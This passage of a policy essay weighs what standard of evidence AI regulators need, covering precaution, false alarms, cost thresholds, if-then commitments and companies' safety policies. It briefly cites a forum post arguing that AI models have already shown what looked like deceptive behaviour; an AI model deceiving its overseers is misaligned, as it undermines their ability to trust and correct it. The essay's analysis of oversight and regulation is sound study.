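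*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, gives two examples of disasters that people could have predicted without a recent precedent. Geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt, though it had been quiet for more than a century. The other example, the attacks of 11 September 2001, is less convincing, because it is easy to pick out the right warning afterwards from all those that came to nothing.

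Bommasani and colleagues make the same point with the example of a nuclear weapon. Nobody needs to see one explode to know that it would do great harm. But that prediction relies on well-tested physics, and the geologists could measure earthquakes. No theory of similar quality exists for how people might lose control of AI. A prediction without a precedent can be strong evidence only if the theory or measurements behind it are strong.

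A few small incidents sometimes precede a major one. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee describes a drug and two industrial chemicals that regulators restricted quickly after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or low sperm counts. The break-ins of 2026 may be a similar warning about cyberattacks. But an engineered virus could kill thousands in its first outbreak, with no earlier cases to alert anyone.

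3. *Developers control much of the evidence, so a high bar rewards not looking.*

If a regulator can act only on strong evidence of danger, a developer can protect itself by not running tests that might produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone who sues. The advice has some basis, since in Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) a California court upheld damages against the carmaker after jurors saw internal documents about the dangers of its fuel tanks.

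Tobacco companies studied the dangers of smoking but hid what they found. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Bommasani and colleagues write that the manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, while the companies paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. The first warning the United States required on cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

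The smoking case has limited relevance to forecasts because the harm was already documented. It mainly shows that a determined industry can cast doubt on documented harm as well as on forecasts.

The fossil-fuel case is closer. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Bommasani and colleagues put the accuracy of Exxon's internal projections of global warming at 63 to 83 percent. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

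The companies in both industries already had the evidence, but nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding comparable proof of a coming catastrophe. Some commenters on a draft of the California Report replied that AI companies are more cooperative, because they publish safety reports and have outsiders attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that the motives are the same.

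Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess which of three calls for more evidence was about AI. One is from the letter opposing SB 1047, one is from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, and one is from a 1990 paper against climate action. The three sound alike, but honest people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is poor.

Leaded petrol may be the best comparison. Gee writes that the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s. A regulator who demanded strong evidence in those years would have been relying largely on the industry for evidence against its own product.

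One remedy is to make companies investigate the risks they create. *Community-Initiated Breast Cancer and Environment Studies and the Precautionary Principle* summarises the 1998 Wingspread Statement on precaution, in which a group of advocates and scientists proposed that those who create a risk should be responsible for studying and preventing it. A regulator could require such tests without accepting weaker evidence for a ban. But if a company runs them badly or late, the regulator still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

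4. *Acting too early does less lasting damage than acting too late.*

People who argue for a lower bar often leave this premise unstated, but without it they have shown only that waiting is dangerous. The California Report supports it with the example of seat belts, which the United States has required in new cars since 1968. By one official estimate, they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and cars are just as useful with them. The report also cites the Stern Review, a study for the British government, which estimated that reducing greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1 percent of the world's annual output, while doing nothing would cost 5 to 20 percent in the long term.

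Restricting a general-purpose AI model could have much greater downsides than fitting a seat belt. If a rule delays a medicine that the model would have helped discover, some patients will die waiting for it, which is also an irreversible harm.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strong precautionary principle can forbid both action and inaction. For example, hospitals might use an AI model to find weaknesses in their own software while criminals use the same model to attack them. Leaving the model available might cause a hospital to shut down, but so might suspending it. A rule against anything that could cause serious harm would prohibit both choices, leaving the regulator with no guidance.

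A defender of precaution can answer that officials should compare the risks of AI with the risks of regulating it. Sunstein largely agrees. He accepts milder forms of precaution and would support special measures against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials also consider the measures' downsides. His objection rules out a lower standard of evidence that applies only to the risks of AI and ignores the risks of regulation.

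### How often precaution was a false alarm

If officials had often restricted things that turned out to be harmless, there would be less reason to think acting early is the smaller mistake. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined whether this had happened in a chapter of the 2013 edition of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 cases that others had called false positives, meaning that a government had regulated something as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. They analysed each case in detail to see whether the label was right.

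Only four of the 88 alleged false positives were judged to be real ones, according to the European Environment Agency. These were the American response to swine flu and the regulation of saccharin, irradiated food and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, no government had acted on the alarm, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

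The swine flu case also illustrates Sunstein's objection. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Officials stopped the campaign after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

Four out of 88, or about 5 percent, is not the rate at which precaution fails, because Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had complained about, not with a list of all precautionary rules. The 88 would not include an unnecessary rule that nobody wrote about, or a useful product that a company abandoned because of a rule. Their review is good evidence that critics of precaution often choose bad examples, but it gives little indication of how many better examples the critics overlooked.

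Their categories also tend to favour precaution. A case that scientists have not settled may turn out to be a false alarm. A false warning that no government acted on is not a regulatory mistake, but it matters to someone deciding whether to believe the next warning. A rule that replaces one risk with another may do more harm than good, even though the original risk was real.

Allan Mazur took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about subjects such as fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills, and used decades of hindsight to separate the true warnings from the false alarms. A sample like his is more useful for estimating how often warnings prove right than one drawn from complaints about overregulation. However, old health warnings may be a poor guide to warnings about AI.

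A low rate of false alarms would not prove that officials had set the right standard. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why bodily responses such as anxiety and vomiting often occur when there is no danger. The response usually does little harm, while missing a real danger can be fatal, so a well-adjusted system produces many false alarms.

Suppose it costs $1 million to check an AI model for a dangerous fault, and missing the fault would cost $1 billion. The check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.1 percent, and near that threshold about 999 of every 1,000 checks will find nothing. Regulators who almost never raise a false alarm about such faults are probably checking too rarely. But a precaution that costs $500 million is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 50 percent. Nesse's reasoning therefore supports cheap precautions much more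 strongly than expensive ones such as a ban.

### Equal scrutiny, different claims

The arguments for one standard and for two are easier to reconcile if a regulator demands equally good evidence for incident records and forecasts without requiring both to prove the same thing, though this third position has its own premises.

1. *A record and a forecast make different claims.*

A company that reports a break-in has to show that it happened, while the university team only has to show that the risk of a hospital shutdown is high enough to matter. In the Benzene case, Justice Stevens also asked for proof that a risk was high enough to matter.

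2. *A regulator can scrutinise the evidence for both in the same way.*

Outsiders would check the company's logs and each number that the team multiplied.

A supporter of a lower standard may object that this amounts to a single high standard, because the evidence for a rare catastrophe will nearly always be worse than the logs of a break-in. But scrutiny can also show that imprecise evidence is good enough. If the plausible probability of a shutdown is between 0.5 and 18 percent, a regulator that considers anything above 0.1 percent unacceptable can act without knowing the exact figure. If the regulator considers 5 percent acceptable, the range is too wide to settle whether it should act.

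3. *So the quality required should be the same, and only the claim should differ.*

Several writers have made similar proposals. In the same European Environment Agency volume, Gee argues for different strengths of evidence for different purposes. His approach is less strict than equal scrutiny, since officials could act in time on weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a cause. The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues proposes a "blueprint" linking particular model capabilities or demonstrated harms to policy responses, so that people who disagree about the future could still agree on what to do in each case. Casper and colleagues reply that the proposal is too vague for anyone to tell when it is complete.

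An article in Transformer, an AI publication, proposes that experts, companies and governments agree in advance to restrict a model if it shows certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving advice that would help a terrorist. A regulator would then have to prove what the model can do now, which is much easier than proving that an attack will follow. Choosing the capabilities still requires a forecast of which ones would lead to serious harm.

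Equal scrutiny deals well with the worry that fears have no natural limit, since an invented probability would fail it. It also makes officials accountable, because they must publish their data and reasoning. Forecasts become harder to manipulate, though a forecaster can still choose convenient assumptions. Regulators can act on a well-supported risk before a first catastrophe. Basharzad and Casado would have to support their predictions about the damage from regulation in the same way.

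Sunstein's objection becomes more manageable when the danger of a model and the danger of restricting it have to pass the same checks, but someone still has to choose between them and decide how much risk to accept. Two officials may agree that a shutdown has a 5 percent chance of happening and that preventing it would cost $200 million, and still disagree about whether to act. They may also disagree about how much extra weight to give an irreversible harm.

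Equal scrutiny is least useful when the developer controls the evidence. If a company has never tested whether its model can help someone make a weapon, there are no results to examine, and a forecast based on public information may be too weak to meet the standard. The company would then benefit from not having run the test, unless the law required it to do so or gave it the burden of proof.

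## Matching the evidence to the burden of the measure

A 5 percent chance of a hospital shutdown may justify making developers report break-ins but not keeping a model off the market. An unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban can cost billions of dollars. A regulator can check the university team's estimate to learn whether to believe the 5 percent figure. It also has to know what each measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent to decide whether a 5 percent chance justifies that measure.

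### A threshold for each measure

Let *p* be the probability of a harm over the next year, *H* the size of the harm in dollars, *e* the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. The expected benefit of the measure is p × e × H, so the regulator should act when

p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

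p > C ÷ (e × H)

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI agents could do $10 billion of damage to hospitals. Requiring companies to report break-ins would cost them $5 million and prevent 10 percent of the damage, or $1 billion, by warning hospitals earlier. This requirement is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 0.5 percent (5 million ÷ 1 billion). Delaying a model's release by six months would cost $2 billion and prevent half the damage, or $5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40 percent (2 billion ÷ 5 billion). The delay has a higher threshold because it costs 400 times as much as the reporting requirement but prevents only five times as much damage.

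Now suppose that forecasters can only put the probability between 0.1 and 10 percent. The table adds two more invented measures, registering the model with an agency and adding safeguards against misuse.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Threshold | Worthwhile at 0.1%? | Worthwhile at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the model | $50,000 | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Report break-ins | $5 million | 10% | 0.5% | No | Yes |
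| Add safeguards | $100 million | 40% | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Delay release | $2 billion | 50% | 40% | No | No |

The range is very wide, but it settles two of the four decisions. The regulator should require registration and should not delay the release, whichever forecaster is right. Better evidence could change only the decisions on the reporting duty and the safeguards.

If the regulator must decide on those two measures now, it should use the average of its estimates, because the expected benefit rises in proportion to *p*. With equal weights, the average of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent is 3.7 percent, which is high enough to justify both. If the regulator used the middle value of 1 percent, it would reject the safeguards. The average depends heavily on the highest estimate, so the regulator should check that one most carefully.

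### Where the numbers mislead

The formula still depends on guessed probabilities when the harm is enormous. If the feared catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, a probability of only one in 25,000 would justify the same release delay. Nobody can tell a one-in-10,000 chance of such an event from a one-in-100,000 chance, but only the first would justify the delay.

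A regulator therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence, like the European courts' rule against purely hypothetical risks, before it puts a probability into the formula. It could require some experiment, precedent or tested theory behind each step from the model to the harm. This will sometimes exclude a danger that turns out to be real. The regulator can reduce this problem by paying for research into dangers that fail the test, since research is cheap and may supply the missing evidence. The same minimum should apply to the claim that a six-month delay would deprive the world of a cure for cancer.

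The share of harm prevented is often harder to estimate than the probability. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, the delay might prevent 5 percent of the damage instead of 50. The threshold would then be 400 percent, which no probability can reach. A regulator that has proven a serious danger may therefore still have no good reason to restrict one company.

Costs are uncertain too, and the developer usually knows them best and has a reason to exaggerate them. Some costs can be measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power a training run needs. If a run uses $500 million of computing (an invented figure), that adds about $100 million. The cost of delaying a model is much more speculative, because it includes products that nobody has built yet.

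Some harms are hard to express in dollars. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), warns that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. For example, an official who leaves the loss of privacy after a break-in out of *H* has decided that it doesn't count, even if the calculation looks neutral. Publishing the inputs would at least let others object.

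### What waiting is worth

A regulator can also postpone its decision until it knows more. Suppose the probability of the hospital harm is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and a test could reveal which. At 10 percent, the safeguards prevent an expected $400 million of damage for $100 million. At the two lower probabilities, they cost more than they save. Requiring them immediately produces an average gain of $48 million. A regulator that already knew the test result would require them only at 10 percent, for an average gain of $100 million. Although the test prevents no damage itself, it is worth up to $52 million, the difference between the two average gains.

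This assumes that the result arrives immediately. If the harm is equally likely throughout the year, and the safeguards cost the same whenever the developer adds them, a three-month wait reduces the average gain to about $67 million. That is still better than acting without the result. After a six-month wait the gain is only about $33 million, so the regulator would have done better to require the safeguards at the start. The biology trial took more than a year. Anthropic (2026), which supported an extensive laboratory trial of this kind, complains that such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

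Waiting does the most harm when it permanently removes an option, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. An agency can often avoid the dilemma by ordering temporary safeguards while the test runs. It can also adjust the deadline to the strength of the evidence, as the court did in *Reserve Mining*.

### Process rules and restrictions

In food law, a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a restriction. The formula supports Casper and colleagues' preference for early process rules. The case for these rules is stronger than the formula suggests, because it counts only the harm a measure prevents directly. A reporting duty also produces evidence for later decisions, and such evidence was worth millions of dollars in the example above. American law already reflects the difference to some extent, since the EPA needs only a more-than-theoretical suspicion to order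 tests of a chemical.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt before they agree on which AI risks are serious. The rules include registering frontier models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. They counted nine as fully in place in the European Union in February 2025. In the United States they counted only one, which was having a government institute for AI. American states have since added several of the rules.

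Computing power is a poor measure of danger, so it would be a weak basis for a ban. It is easier to justify as a trigger for registration alone, because the usual mistake is that a harmless company has to fill in some forms.

A process rule can still be burdensome, however. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but if the test takes six months, it delays the developer as much as a restriction would. A regulator should judge a rule by the burden it actually imposes. Article 93 of the EU AI Act fits this approach only partly, because it requires a substantiated concern before the Commission requests safeguards but specifies no stronger evidence for a recall.

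### Deciding in advance

Regulators can make some of these calculations before a dangerous model exists. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal its weights. A developer that cannot meet these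 conditions should not release the model or even store it.

People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects such a model next year expects the safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never exist expects to pay only for some tests.

But it is difficult to find out whether a model has the capability. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which volunteers try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Researchers can instead use a harmless substitute for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn which steps are hardest. In 2024, most developers relied on much simpler question-and-answer tests. Since a model may do better with different prompts or tools, Karnofsky proposes making safeguards mandatory early, when tests suggest that the model is close to having the capability.

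He also accepts that if-then commitments suit some risks better than others. They are designed for a few large, preventable disasters. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, so a regulator may do better to watch for them and react.

### What became of the companies' commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's policy set safeguards for each level of capability and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

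In February 2026 the company dropped its implied promise to pause, a decision Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works for Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, so he has an interest in defending it, but he also admits his own mistakes. He had imagined that tests would show a single line between safe and dangerous models. Instead, more than nine months after activating the protections, the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects models to stay for a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

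The consequences of crossing a threshold also affected how people judged the evidence. Anthropic's next set of safeguards might have required protection against theft by governments, and Karnofsky thought achieving that would take a pause of perhaps years. Declaring that a model needed those safeguards could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A regulator should expect the same pressure wherever a company's own finding triggers a burdensome measure.

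Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They still worried that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use the change as an excuse. Some readers were harsher. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always presented these policies as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses for when competitors did not cooperate. That is true of his 2024 essay, where he says voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low. But the commenter is right that a regulator cannot rely on a commitment the company is free to change.

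OpenAI's thresholds led to a more visible response. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it slowed the training of more capable models, in part by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company also cited the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have led to the slowdown.

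At the same time, OpenAI began rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Revising old thresholds can be sensible, but a company that does so just as its model reaches them invites the suspicion that it is loosening them to accommodate the model. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met such conditions. Those triggers might have been too crude, or people may have become used to behaviour that should worry them.

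A legal threshold would solve some of these problems, because it would apply to competitors too and an agency would have to explain any change in public. OpenAI now also favours common rules. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of shared thresholds. The proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how to pass the first check.

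Law would not remove the grey zone, however. Legislators also have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

### Who loses when the tests are inconclusive

When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, the model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but stays in the laboratory if the developer has to prove safety. Developers can test their own models more cheaply than anyone else can, so it makes sense for the law to require them to produce the evidence, but they should not necessarily lose every case in which it is unclear. The formula suggests that a developer could bear the burden of proof for a safeguard that costs little compared with the feared harm, while the regulator bears it for a long delay.

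Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, so requiring developers to prove that there is no risk would amount to a ban. The law should set a limit instead, and whether a developer can prove that a model is within it can depend on whether the limit is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The biology trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a beginner's chance of success. But very few people succeeded in either group, so a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A developer could have used the trial to prove "less than 15 points better" for beginners using those models, but not "less than double". If thousands of people might try to make a weapon, even 7 points could be too much, and the regulator would need a lower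 limit and a larger trial.

Developers have accepted parts of this burden voluntarily. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new "safety cases", or structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. But OpenAI's own staff and leaders decide whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic's old policy promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but Williams and Freund report that it no longer makes this promise.

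In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal version in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and hire an independent evaluator. Under one option, an agency could impose a remedy only for specific violations, such as a missing report, or if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

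This would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But it would recreate the pressure Karnofsky described, because a developer that honestly reported a significant risk would give the agency grounds to block its model. The independent evaluator would have to counter that pressure. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to companies at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

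### Expiry dates and duties to review

A restriction based on a forecast should usually expire unless the regulator renews it. The regulator then has to produce current evidence, so the company doesn't have to prove that an old prediction has failed. An expiry date also limits the harm from a mistake. In the proposed framework, emergency remedies against an imminent catastrophe could take effect before a court ruled, but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

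Process rules are better suited to a duty to review, under which the rule continues until someone changes it. If a reporting duty expired, the regulator would stop receiving the records it needs to decide whether to bring the duty back.

Review dates should depend on how quickly the evidence changes. Anthropic proposes that an agency reconsider at least once a year which developers the law covers, and that developers publish risk reports every six months, or more often if progress accelerates. A yearly review is reasonable for deciding which companies are large enough to regulate, but it would be too infrequent for a threshold based on a model's hacking ability.

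Expiry dates can also end a good rule too soon. If a restriction prevents attacks, its opponents will point to the lack of attacks as proof that the restriction is unnecessary. The regulator should therefore decide whether to renew it based on new test results, near misses and attempts that the safeguards blocked, as well as completed attacks.

### Whether light duties grow into heavy ones

Companies may resist even a light reporting duty because they expect it to lead to stricter rules. A regulator that collects reports hires staff to read them, finds problems and asks for more power. Casper and colleagues accept that this kind of creep happens and can harm the industry. They reply that people would still have to decide on any later restriction, and would do so based on what they had learned from the reports. Opposing the reports for this reason means keeping information from the public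 because it might persuade people to support restrictions.

The objection has some historical support. Companies' voluntary safety policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* openly sets out a path from transparency to government power to block a model. But requirements can also become lighter. New York removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases from its bill before it became law, and Anthropic dropped its own implied commitment to pause. Kaminski worries about nearly the opposite problem, that risk regulation tends to assume a technology will be used and tries to fix it without asking whether it should be used at all.

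The reply by Casper and colleagues is good but incomplete, because officials sometimes expand their powers without good evidence. Legislators can make this harder by writing a separate evidentiary threshold for each measure into the statute. A reporting duty would then give the agency no power to delay a release. To do that, the agency would have to show separately that the greater burden was justified.

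Fear of escalation can also make the evidence less reliable. If engineers believe that honestly reporting a near miss could lead to a ban, they have a reason to describe it as a routine fault, just as Anthropic's staff had a reason to place a model below a threshold that would bring burdensome requirements. A law could promise not to penalise a company merely for reporting an incident promptly, while still letting the regulator use the report as a reason to test the model. The company would still have an incentive to stay silent, since the test might lead to a restriction, so the regulator would also need to penalise concealment and protect employees who reveal it.
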